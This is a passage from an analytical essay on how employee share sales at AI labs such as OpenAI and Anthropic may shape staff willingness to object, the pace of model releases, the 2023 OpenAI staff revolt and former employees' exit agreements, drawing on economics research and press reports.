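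The comparison between accused companies and others is weaker evidence than it looks, because the accused companies already granted more options before the misreporting began. That earlier difference accounts for nearly two-thirds of the later gap. Fortune (2017) puts the increase during misreporting at only 14%, close to the rise from 2.17% to 2.49% within the accused companies. Young, fast-growing companies tend to pay in options, and they may also be more tempted to exaggerate their results.

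The same kind of difference between companies could explain why whistleblowers were rarer where grants were larger. Call and colleagues acknowledge they could not observe why employees spoke or stayed silent, and describe their evidence as "circumstantial". In a discussion of the paper, Sloan agrees, finds the evidence "puzzling in several respects" and asks for more work to rule out other explanations. The study makes it plausible that larger grants kept employees silent, but cannot show how many of these employees would have spoken if they had owned less stock.

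Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies giving ordinary staff more options did more to flatter their reported profits. They did this more by changing how they ran the business, for example by cutting or delaying useful spending, than through accounting choices. The link was weaker where outsiders watched the company closely, and neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained it. If stock affects spending this way, it could also affect how long a lab tests a model before release, though nobody has run that comparison.

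The freedom to sell may make silence more attractive. An employee who can sell soon has a reason to keep bad news quiet until then, while one who must hold the stock for years will lose money when the problem comes out. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) reports an experiment on managers. According to *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, those who held unrestricted stock, which the owner may sell at any time, were less likely to blow the whistle. This counts against tender offers only for the shares an employee has yet to sell, because money from an earlier sale gives no reason to protect the price.

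Rewards for exposing fraud can outweigh employees' financial interest in their company's stock. The US False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such fraud is common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in their sample, but only 14% of the frauds in other industries. The healthcare figure works out to only about nine cases, but *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), which used more data, also suggests that rewards encourage whistleblowing. It found that whistleblowers filed more lawsuits after appeal courts made the rewards more generous.

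This shows that money can change whether people speak when they receive it only for speaking, but employees receive cash from a tender offer whether or not they object.

### Quitting after a windfall

Lottery prizes come closer to money with no strings attached. For *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s and obtained their official earnings records. In their main sample, they compared 237 winners of prizes paid in instalments over 20 years (median total $635,000) with 259 season-ticket holders who had won only small one-off sums. For each dollar of yearly prize money, winners earned about 11 cents less a year from work.

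The largest prizes had a much more visible effect. Among 43 people who won more than $2 million, 70% had earnings from work in the year they won, but only 33% did six years later. The share in the comparison group also fell, from 69% to 57%, as expected for people in their fifties. The prizes therefore seem to have led about a quarter of the big winners to stop working.

The big lottery winners who showed this effect received an average of $160,000 a year, about nine times what they had earned from work in the year before they won. The $1.2 million from the worked example, spread over 20 years, comes to $60,000 a year. If earnings fall by 11 cents for each dollar received, the employee would earn $6,600 a year less, or about 2% of a $320,000 salary. That is a small incentive to quit, and the calculation overstates it, because a tender offer, unlike a lottery prize, only changes the form of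 wealth employees already have.

Lottery winners who stopped working also weren't doing so in protest. If large sums mainly lead people to work less, some of the employees best able to challenge a lab will retire instead, leaving behind colleagues who have less money and more unvested stock.

### How far this applies to AI researchers

A sought-after AI researcher who loses a job may find another within days, and so hardly needs savings to cover the lost salary. Almost all of *L* is therefore unvested stock, some of which a rival lab may replace with a grant of its own. Dahl and Knepper's results on unemployment also suggest that a strong job market already makes workers readier to complain. The studies of unemployment benefits therefore probably overstate how much a cash cushion would add to this researcher's readiness to object or quit.

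People who publicly accuse their employer may find it harder to get another job. Many of the whistleblowers studied by Dyck and colleagues said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed accounting problems at Xerox, predicted that his client would never again find a job in corporate America. A reward may not make up for this. Three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million to $70 million under the False Claims Act, but the outcome of such lawsuits is uncertain and the money can take five or ten years to arrive.

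Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and a researcher who has embarrassed one of them may worry about how the others will react. Savings matter much more to this researcher than to a colleague who moves quietly to a competitor. If the researcher left a $320,000 salary for a $120,000 job at a university or a charity, the $1.2 million from the tender offer would cover the difference for six years. A cushion may therefore help researchers leave the industry more than it helps them argue inside it.

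Most of the whistleblowing research also deals with lawbreaking, such as false accounts or unsafe workplaces. AI employees may instead object to something legal, like a release date or an optimistic reading of a test result. They may have no regulator to approach and no reward to hope for, and colleagues can honestly disagree about whether the danger is real. In these cases, the value of speaking up depends heavily on whether managers will listen, and an employee's cash does not affect that.

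Managers may also respond to bolder staff by telling them less. Collier's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research showing that very large rewards can reduce whistleblowing, because employees stop receiving the information they need to report a problem. A cash cushion encourages employees to speak up less than a bounty does, so managers' reaction should be weaker too. But a lab that expected leaks from newly rich staff could restrict who saw its safety tests, which would make the staff who were freest to object less likely to learn of problems.

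A cushion would most help employees with small savings, large grants and no established reputation, who are often recent hires. The two-year holding rule in OpenAI's October 2025 sale excluded many of them.

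## Does the prospect of the next sale reward fast scaling?

Critics of tender offers argue that the prospect of another sale gives staff a reason to want their lab to scale quickly, by training larger models and selling them to more customers. Investors pay more in a funding round when revenue is growing fast, and the next sale usually uses that round's price. An employee who plans to sell after the next round therefore gains if the lab releases its new model before the round.

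### From funding round to sale price

Most tender offers match or exceed the valuation from the company's latest funding round, according to Carta's *Tender-offer activity reaches a four-year high*, which draws on the sales Carta runs for private companies. Start-ups often hold a sale soon after a round, because outside investors have just shown what they will pay. Even when at least a year had passed since the round, the median discount was zero. In *Private Market Liquidity*, a market review by the law firm Gunderson, 60% of recent tender offers were priced exactly at the latest round.

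The AI labs have mostly followed this pattern. Anthropic held its first buyback two months after its March 2025 funding round. *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026) reports that the company's next sale, in early 2026, accompanied a round that valued it at $380 billion including the new money, more than double the $183 billion of the previous September. OpenAI's August 2026 buyback used the price from its March round. *IPO前再套现* (李), a Chinese news report that cites CNBC, reports that the company had planned the sale since that round.

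OpenAI's October 2025 sale was an exception because, according to Barchart, the sale itself set the company's new $500 billion valuation. Staff were still paid for growth, since the buyers were responding to what the company had achieved in the meantime.

Revenue can move these prices quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $19 billion in March 2026 to more than $30 billion in April, according to *Anthropic closes tender offer below its $6B target* (Drecksler, 2026). Investors' offers of $800 billion or more came the same month. Labs earn much of their revenue by selling access to their models, so releasing a better model sooner will usually bring in more money before investors set the next price.

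A planned share sale can also make a short delay in releasing a model expensive for employees. Suppose an employee plans to sell $2 million of stock after the next funding round, and investors would pay 10% more if a new model were already out. If the release is delayed until after the round, the employee receives $200,000 less for those shares. The delay doesn't permanently lower the value of the employee's other shares, which catches up once the model is out.

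The employee could avoid the $200,000 loss by waiting for a later sale, unless they need the money for a house or a tax bill. The lab can also move the sale. OpenAI staff were due to sell shares in 2023, but the deal did not close until February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). A lab that sets the date can finish its safety tests and release the model before holding the tender offer, so there is less pressure to rush than there would be if the date were fixed.

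Delays don't always lower a lab's share price, either. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company wanted to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and that no specific incident had prompted the decision.

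One day's share price is weak evidence about what investors want. Amodei's announcement also called for mandatory testing and a slowdown across the industry, which investors may have expected to hold back Anthropic's rivals too. A six-week delay is much shorter than a year-long pause. But employees who supported this delay did not have to choose between their views and their wealth that day.

### Staying for the next sale

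In *Startup Tender Offers Hit Record 16K Employees in 2025*, Walker says that executives before 2020 worried tender offers would lead employees to leave, but that the offers now seem to be a major way of keeping staff. Walker runs Carta's research team and describes this as a general impression, so it is an informed opinion about companies' motives, not a measurement of how long employees stay.

Many start-ups give employees a reason to stay by excluding people who leave from later share sales. In the median tender offer that Carta ran over three and a half years, no former employees were eligible. OpenAI and Anthropic have both let former employees sell, which makes this reason to stay much weaker there.

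People who resign from either lab still give up their unvested stock and any later grants. Repeated sales make those grants more attractive by showing that employees can turn them into cash within a few years. They may also affect who stays, because employees who doubt the lab's prospects can sell what they have and leave, while those who expect rapid growth have the most to gain by staying. Over several sales, the remaining staff could become more optimistic on average even if nobody changed their mind.

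### The horizon effect

An employee who sells shares before an accident, a lawsuit or a ban avoids the loss that a colleague who keeps theirs for ten years would bear. Whether employees gain from caution therefore depends partly on how long they expect to hold their stock. Economists call this a horizon effect.

Suppose an employee owns $10 million of vested stock in a lab that has just finished a model. The lab can release it now or test it for another six months. Releasing it now would raise the share price by 5% before the next tender offer. It would also add a 10% chance that a serious accident after the tender offer would cut the share price by 60%.

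The expected loss from the accident is 10% of 60%, or 6%. For an employee who sells nothing, an early release makes the stock worth $10 million × 1.05 × 0.94 = $9.87 million on average, so more testing is better. An employee who sells everything in the tender offer receives $10.5 million and bears none of the risk.

| Share of stock sold in the next tender offer | Average value with early release | Value with more testing | Gain from early release |
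|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.87m | $10m | −$130,000 |
| 20% | $9.996m | $10m | −$4,000 |
| 50% | $10.185m | $10m | $185,000 |
| All | $10.5m | $10m | $500,000 |

With these numbers, an employee gains from the early release only if they plan to sell more than about 21% of their stock. The employee in the earlier example sold $2 million out of $15 million, or 13%, so they would still do better if the lab kept testing.

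Repeated sales change the result when the accident would come later. If it could happen only after three tender offers, and the employee sold a fifth of their remaining stock in each, they would have sold 49% of their original stock by then. They would then gain about $177,000 from the early release, assuming the share price otherwise stayed level. Tender offers therefore weaken caution most for dangers that take longer to appear, such as a security flaw that attackers find years later.

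Selling stock weakens an employee's financial reasons for both caution and speed, because shares they have already sold neither earn them money from the release nor lose them money in the accident. If a long-term holder had sold half of the $10 million before the question arose, the early release would cost them $65,000 on average instead of $130,000.

The example assumes that buyers in the tender offer do not know about the added danger. If they did, they would pay 6% less, and even an employee who sold everything would receive only $9.87 million. The horizon effect is therefore strongest when people inside the lab know about a problem that investors have not noticed.

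A long holding period gives employees a financial reason to care about the company's future, but it rewards caution only about harms that would cost the lab money. If an accident did $50 billion of damage to other people and the lab had to pay $1 billion of it, shareholders would have little financial reason to care about the other $49 billion.

Shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips, fell sharply in the six months after its IPO, hurting employees who had kept theirs, according to Pau in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Employees who had sold early avoided that loss on the shares they sold. The fall had no reported link to safety, but a fall caused by an accident would likewise hurt employees only on the shares they still held.

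### One employee among thousands

An ordinary employee has little effect on the valuation, which is a serious objection to both the argument about speed and the horizon effect. Someone with $15 million of stock in a lab worth $1 trillion owns 0.0015% of it. If this employee insisted on extra tests that cut the lab's value by $1 billion, their stake would lose $15,000. If they had already sold $2 million of stock, they would lose $13,000. Few people with that much money would compromise on safety for either sum, and few engineers can move the valuation by $1 billion on their own.

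The incentive is much stronger for leaders, who own more of the company and have more say in its decisions. At the IPO price, a 0.1% fall in the share price would cost each of Anthropic's co-founders about $20 million. But share sales barely change how much the largest holders own, so these leaders have a strong reason to want growth with or without tender offers, and little reason to ignore an accident that would happen after the next sale.

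Tender offers may still affect a lab's leaders through their staff. Managers know that many employees are counting on a sale, and that a low price or a cancelled offer would upset people whom rivals want to hire. A chief executive who doesn't plan to sell could therefore bring forward a release to support the share price for employees who do.

Small individual incentives could also add up through shared norms. At the time of the listing, a complaint that lowered Anthropic's share price by 0.1% would have cost its employees a combined $232 million, or about $44,000 each on average. The person who complained might easily accept their own loss but still dread their colleagues' reaction.

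This can happen without colleagues mentioning money. They might describe the person as alarmist, or ask for more proof of danger than of safety. People also tend to find arguments convincing when the conclusion suits them, so employees could come to believe that fast releases are safe without calculating what they would earn from one.

Employees have the most influence over the valuation when they act together. If thousands refuse to work on a model or threaten to resign, they can change its release date, and each has a real financial interest in the outcome. OpenAI's staff revolt of November 2023, while a share sale was pending, is the closest thing to a test of this at a lab.

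The objection therefore rules out the idea that each engineer cuts corners to raise the price of their own shares. Leaders might still protect a sale on behalf of their staff, or a workforce with a common interest might become less willing to hear bad news.

### Waiting for an IPO instead

A fair test of tender offers compares them with having none. If a private lab paid its staff in stock and never held a tender offer, they would have to wait for an IPO to sell, and the IPO price would also depend on growth. They would reach the IPO with more stock and less cash than employees who had been able to sell earlier, so the price would matter more to them.

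Tender offers don't remove the incentive to go public. Ken Smythe, who runs the investment firm Next Round Capital, made this point when he called them "just a release valve for liquidity", according to Canadian HR Reporter. Both labs needed an IPO to pay for computing power. Employees who had already sold some stock could more easily accept a six-month delay to the IPO for safety reasons, even if they still hoped for a high price.

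An IPO may be years away, while the next tender offer may be only months away. OpenAI's sales of February 2024, December 2024, October 2025 and August 2026 came nine or ten months apart. Without these sales, staff would have had little financial reason to care whether a particular model came out in spring or autumn, as long as it helped the company before the listing. Tender offers slightly reduce the total reward for growth, but staff receive parts of it sooner.

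An IPO has one advantage over a tender offer, which is that a lock-up usually makes employees keep most of their shares for months after the listing. Employees who sell in a tender offer get their money at once. If investors discover during the lock-up that the lab neglected a serious problem, its staff will share the loss. A longer lock-up strengthens this effect but also makes employees wait longer for cash.

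Once the lock-up ends, employees of a listed company can sell far more freely than employees in a capped tender offer, which shortens their financial horizon. Until then, their sale dates may follow the company's results, as they do under Anthropic's lock-up. An employee waiting for one of these dates benefits from a strong quarter, much as an OpenAI employee benefits from a strong funding round.

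### What executives do when their stock vests

No study has measured how tender offers affect release dates or safety work at AI labs. The closest evidence comes from studies of chief executives of listed American companies, who often sell stock soon after it vests. Researchers look at vesting dates, which companies usually set years in advance, because comparing executives who sell with those who don't would be misleading. An executive may sell and cut spending for the same reason, such as bad news that isn't public yet.

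*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) compared 26,724 company quarters between 2006 and 2010 in which different amounts of the chief executive's stock and options were due to vest. When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more stock in the quarter. Growth in spending on research, development and equipment fell by the equivalent of 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company.

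The result is consistent with executives cutting long-term spending to improve profits before they sell. But boards might instead time vesting for periods with fewer good investments, or executives might normally overspend and become more disciplined when they watch the share price. Edmans and colleagues found the same pattern when they used only grants made at least two years earlier, which makes timing by boards less likely. They found no improvement in other costs or in sales growth, though a general drive for efficiency might have improved both. They could not directly observe whether the investments that were cut were worth making.

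Ladika and Sautner's *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* uses an accounting change that comes closer to an experiment. A rule adopted in 2004 required American companies to count stock options as an expense. Companies could avoid the charge for older options by letting them vest early, and 723 did. This cut their chief executives' incentives from unvested stock by 78%.

The rule took effect at different times for different companies, depending on the month their financial year ended. That month has little to do with a company's investment prospects, so Ladika and Sautner could compare similar companies that had reason to speed up vesting in different years. Early vesting led the median company to cut investment by $14 million. Executives whose horizons shortened more made larger cuts. Over the next year, they exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

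After the same early vesting of options, voluntary departures of chief executives rose from 6% to 19% a year, according to research by Jochem, Ladika and Sautner cited in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018). Ladika and Sautner explain that the increase was larger among executives who would otherwise have waited longer for their options to vest, which suggests that unvested stock had kept them in their jobs. A tender offer leaves unvested stock in place, so it should cause far fewer departures than early vesting did.

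Executives can also influence the share price by timing announcements, which requires less sacrifice than cutting investment. Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues used vesting months to predict when chief executives would sell, then counted the news their companies released. In those months, companies published 20% more items whose timing the executive could choose, such as product announcements, and only positive news increased. They published fewer such items in the months before and after, which suggests that executives moved news into the month of the sale.

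One such news item raised the share price by about 0.4% over 16 days, and the median executive sold five days after the news. The average gain was only about $21,040 a year, and Edmans and colleagues do not consider this a major conflict between executives and shareholders. Their results show that people respond to sale dates even for modest sums when the response is easy and legal.

*Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux, 2011) shows in a theoretical model that when a chief executive might be replaced, longer vesting can worsen the short-term thinking it is meant to curb. An executive who would lose unvested options if dismissed has a reason to seek quick results that protect their job. Researchers with large unvested grants could face similar pressure to meet a release deadline.

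### From chief executives to researchers

Chief executives control budgets and announcements, but most AI researchers do not, so the findings apply more directly to a lab's leaders and to the few senior staff who decide whether a model has passed its tests. Even for them, the timing works differently, because an executive at a listed company cannot easily move a vesting date and so changes when news is released, while a private lab can schedule its tender offer after good news.

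The effect could also run in the opposite direction at AI labs. Executives in these studies cut research spending because it lowers current profits, which investors in listed companies watch closely. Investors in AI labs have paid high prices for growth, so a lab leader seeking a better valuation would more likely increase spending on computing power. The studies suggest that executives neglect work whose benefits will appear only after they have sold, which can include safety testing and security, but they do not show that stock sales make companies expand faster.

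On the other hand, lab employees sell much larger amounts than most of these executives did. In quarters when a chief executive had equity vesting, it was worth about $2 million on average. Sellers in OpenAI's October 2025 tender offer received around $11 million each. A larger sum strengthens the temptation, though a researcher has fewer ways to act on it than a chief executive does.

Labs could settle part of the question by publishing how long they tested each model and when they decided to hold each sale. But OpenAI had completed only about eight sales by mid-2026, and Anthropic held very few before it listed. The executive studies needed thousands of observations to detect small effects, and an effect of that size would be almost impossible to see in so few sales.

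## What did the OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023 show?

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, while a sale of staff shares was pending. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and by late Tuesday Altman had his job back.

A nonprofit board then controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to put the nonprofit's public mission ahead of profit. Altman owned no OpenAI equity, according to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises *The Optimist*, a book on the crisis by the journalist Keach Hagey. His employees did own equity, so his dismissal threatened their wealth more directly than his.

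### Five days in November

Four directors voted for the dismissal: OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and the technology entrepreneurs Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave few details. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed from the board, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

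On Sunday the directors appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to join them. On Monday staff circulated a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. More than 500 people had signed by late morning in New York, according to *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023). Sutskever was among the signatories, who numbered 747 of the 770 employees (97%) by the end of the day, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (The Irish Times, 2023).

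Meanwhile, staff were waiting to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, who planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more, at a valuation of $86 billion. The valuation had more than tripled in eight months, according to Ben's Bites' *Open AI share sale will continue*. The offer was due to end at the start of December, and the investors had not yet sent any money.

On Saturday, The Information reported that the sale was in jeopardy. Three former employees who had planned to sell shares now expected no sale or a lower price. By that night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman back. After he returned, The Information reported that the sale was on track to close in December, but it did not close until February 2024. Bloomberg gave the final valuation as $86 billion, while the New York Times put it at $80 billion, according to Sumability's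 *OpenAI Valued at $80 Billion After Microsoft-Backed Tender Offer*.

### The money at stake

Thrive made the link between Altman and the payout explicit. Within hours of his dismissal, it put its investment on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if he returned. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in their 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, in a passage reproduced on Readwise. Shontell wrote on the Monday that the deal would almost certainly fail without him. She also understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the staff letter.

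If current staff had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each. The real average was probably lower, because former employees and other investors could sell too. Long-serving staff would have received far more than recent hires.

Employees also had money at stake in the shares they would not be selling in the tender offer. Best of AI, summarising a Business Insider report, gives a typical equity package as $2 million over four years. An employee holding $2 million of stock at the $86 billion valuation would lose about $1.3 million if the company's value fell back to its earlier $29 billion.

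Toner later gave several motives for the revolt in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said some staff were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, while others loved their team, cared about the work or feared for their jobs. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as summarised on Pedro Doria's wiki, also describes a fear that employees' equity would collapse. The journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), thought most employees preferred to work at a conventional start-up, partly because its prospects would make their equity worth millions.

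These are other people's judgements of why staff signed, and Toner had lost her board seat because of the revolt. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* accepts that self-interest played some part but argues that Toner had not shown it to be the whole explanation. It still counts the staff's support for Altman as modest evidence that the board was wrong.

Sutskever's financial stake in OpenAI does not easily explain his vote to dismiss Altman. The stake was worth about $7 billion in May 2026, when the company was worth about $850 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. If he owned a similar fraction of the company in 2023, his stake was worth roughly $700 million when he voted. But he may not have thought he was putting that money at risk. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, he said he had not expected employees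 to feel strongly either way.

Sutskever also denied under oath that he had worried about losing his equity that weekend. When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, he testified that he had changed sides and signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). Many employees could have given the same reason, but it is hard to separate from money, because OpenAI's collapse would have both ended their work and wiped out their stock.

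### Loyalty to Altman

The three researchers who resigned on the Friday provide the best evidence of loyalty. They left before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and stood to lose their unvested stock if Altman did not return. They may have expected him to start a new company and hire them, but they took a much larger risk than the people who signed a letter three days later.

Most employees publicly backed Altman and Brockman on the Saturday night, according to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. This too came before Microsoft's offer, so the offer cannot have first turned staff against the board. But it came after Thrive had paused the share sale, so the order of events does not show whether staff were motivated by loyalty or money.

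Signing the letter did not prove that someone trusted Altman. Sutskever signed even though he had written a memo to the other directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also signed. She had given directors critical feedback about Altman, though she said that she had already told him all of it and had not supported his removal. Both could doubt Altman as a manager and still prefer his return over the company's breakup.

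### An unexplained decision

In their letter, staff complained mostly about how the board had acted. They wrote that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. They also objected to the directors telling OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

Other accounts support the complaint. At one meeting, executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on Hagey's book. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the Musk trial that he could not get clear answers from the board either, and called its conduct "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so Nadella was not a neutral witness.

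WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to review the affair, found that the directors had acted within their powers, but had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. Toner says they kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. That explains why they gave no warning beforehand, but not why the directors said so little to staff afterwards.

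Distrust of the board is the best-documented motive, because employees stated it in their letter at the time. But they wrote the letter to win a public dispute, so they probably wouldn't have mentioned a payout even if it mattered to them. Distrust and money could also strengthen each other as motives. An employee might accept losing $1.3 million if the directors had shown that Altman was dangerous, but not if the directors refused to explain their reasons.

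### Pressure to sign

Some people who hesitated got pleading calls and messages from colleagues, according to the New Yorker passage on Readwise. Many employees told Business Insider they had felt pressure to sign, according to Best of AI and Wccftech. The Irish Times reports that staff put growing pressure on Sutskever over the weekend.

Toner added that employees were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. If he came back, anyone missing from the list would be easy to identify. Altman has said he disagrees "very significantly" with her recollection of events. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* gives little weight to such general claims, on the guess that a journalist could find frightened employees at almost any large company.

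Pressure from colleagues could have turned a large majority into near-unanimity, but it doesn't explain well how that majority formed. Once 500 people had signed, refusing was conspicuous, and about 250 more signed between late Monday morning and the end of the day. The earliest signatories had no such majority to follow, so they must have had other reasons.

### Microsoft's offer

Toner testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threat to leave and changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, according to California Insider. Nadella testified that Microsoft had completed the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours. He said the company estimated that hiring Altman's team could cost nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reports. That is more than a quarter of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation, which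 suggests that Microsoft expected to replace much of the stock people would give up.

Staff had other offers too. Jones (2023) reports in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of OpenAI researchers who joined his company.

Few employees seem to have wanted to move to Microsoft, though. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), current and former staff told Business Insider that they saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic, and they worried about losing the chance to sell stock at the $86 billion valuation. Microsoft had agreed only verbally to match their pay, and some doubted that it would. Wccftech, also citing Business Insider, describes the threat as a bluff.

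The offer therefore explains much about how staff could demand Altman's return so boldly, but little about why they wanted it. They would keep their jobs and stock if the board gave in, and would still have work if it refused. The offer gave them the kind of freedom that supporters of share sales expect from a cash cushion, but they used it to defend their chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him.

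The Irish Times reports that the directors were at first prepared to find out how many employees would really quit. They gave in the next day, so nobody knows how many would have given up their unvested stock.

### Would staff have acted differently without a pending sale?

Two groups of employees would help answer this. Recent hires had nothing to gain from the tender offer if none of their stock had vested, and some longer-serving staff already had cash from earlier sales. According to TBPN Digest's summary of Hagey's book, nearly 800 employees were in a position to profit from equity sales. That is about the whole workforce, so the figure probably includes people who could sell only in later years.

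OpenAI has not published how many employees had no vested stock or how many had sold shares before, but only 23 people in the whole company did not sign. If 200 employees had no vested stock, at least 177 of them (89%) signed. The same is true of any 200 employees who had sold shares before. Unless these groups were very small, most employees with no vested stock signed without needing an immediate payout, and most who had sold shares signed despite having had one already.

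This does not show that money had no influence. New hires held unvested stock that would lose value if OpenAI collapsed, and employees who had sold shares earlier had probably kept some. Signing was also easy, and colleagues were watching, so a person with $2 million in the bank and one with nothing could both sign while caring very different amounts about the result.

The stage the sale had reached probably mattered more than whether OpenAI held sales at all. Consider an employee with $3 million of stock who plans to sell $1 million of it:

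- If the sale has already closed, the employee has $0.6 million in cash after 40% tax, which the board's decision cannot touch, and $2 million of stock still at risk.
- If the sale is pending, all $3 million is at risk, and the employee could lose the expected cash within weeks.
- If no sale is planned, all $3 million is at risk, but the employee has no payout date to protect.

Until a share sale closes, staff are as financially exposed to the company as they would be without one, and they all have the same reason to want continuity during the same few weeks. Buyers also gain power, because they can refuse to pay if they dislike the company's leadership. At OpenAI, a sale was pending when the directors tried to use their strongest power, the right to replace the chief executive. If the sale had closed in October, staff would have had less to lose and Thrive could not have withheld payment.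 The revolt is therefore better evidence against leaving a sale open during a dispute than against letting staff sell.

The revolt is also weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. WilmerHale concluded that the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, repeated this finding in his reply to Toner (Gizmodo, 2024). Toner says Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, so safety was part of her reason for distrusting him. But the directors did not ask staff to give up money for a delayed release or a safer model, so we don't know whether staff would have agreed.

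The outcome did weaken the people who had tried to check Altman. Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Altman stayed, while the board members most concerned with safety left. Later directors also know that staff once forced a board to reverse its decision, which could make them slower to act even when they have good reasons.

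This was a single revolt, and there is no similar group of employees who faced the same dismissal without a pending sale. Money, loyalty, distrust and pressure all pushed staff towards signing, and Microsoft made signing less risky. Records of when each person signed and how much stock they held could help separate these motives, but nobody has published them. Researchers could learn more from a case where a board removed a chief executive after a sale had closed, or explained to staff in detail why it was taking a safety decision that would cost them money.

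## Can a lab use access to share sales to keep staff quiet?

Shareholders in a listed company can criticise its managers and sell their shares the same day. The buyer does not know who is selling, and the company has no say in the trade. A private lab controls its own tender offers, so it could exclude a critic, who would keep their shares but could have no way to sell them.

A lab could use its control over share sales to reward silence without firing anyone or cutting pay. It could leave critics out of the next sale, or write a seemingly neutral rule that excludes them. It may not have to do either, because some employees will keep quiet if they merely suspect that critics will miss out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that dependence on company-run tender offers gives labs "enormous leverage" over their staff.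 Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection.

### The cost of missing a sale

A former employee might have $0.5 million in savings and $4 million of vested stock. Selling half the stock would bring in $1.2 million after 40% tax. If the lab excludes this person from the sale, they must keep all of the stock until the company lists.

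Suppose the share price is equally likely to double or halve by then. Under log utility, missing the sale is as bad as losing about $69,000 for certain, or 2% of the person's after-tax wealth. The loss is small because the stock they have to keep gains value on average. If there is also a 10% chance that the stock becomes worthless, with doubling and halving still equally likely, the equivalent loss rises to about $385,000, or 13%.

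Missing one sale is therefore a mild punishment for people who trust the lab to prosper but a severe one for people who fear it will collapse. Employees who resign because they think a lab is reckless are more likely to fear collapse. Being excluded from every sale would be worse still if the company never went public, because the shareholder might never get any money for the stock.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

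Until 2024, OpenAI's contracts put former employees' vested stock at risk, as well as their chance to sell it. The paperwork staff signed on joining said they would lose their vested equity unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. A general release is usually a promise not to bring legal claims, but the exit agreement OpenAI gave departing staff also contained a promise not to criticise the company.

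Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. It reported, in a passage quoted by the blogger Willison, that the promise lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. According to Business Insider, a California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

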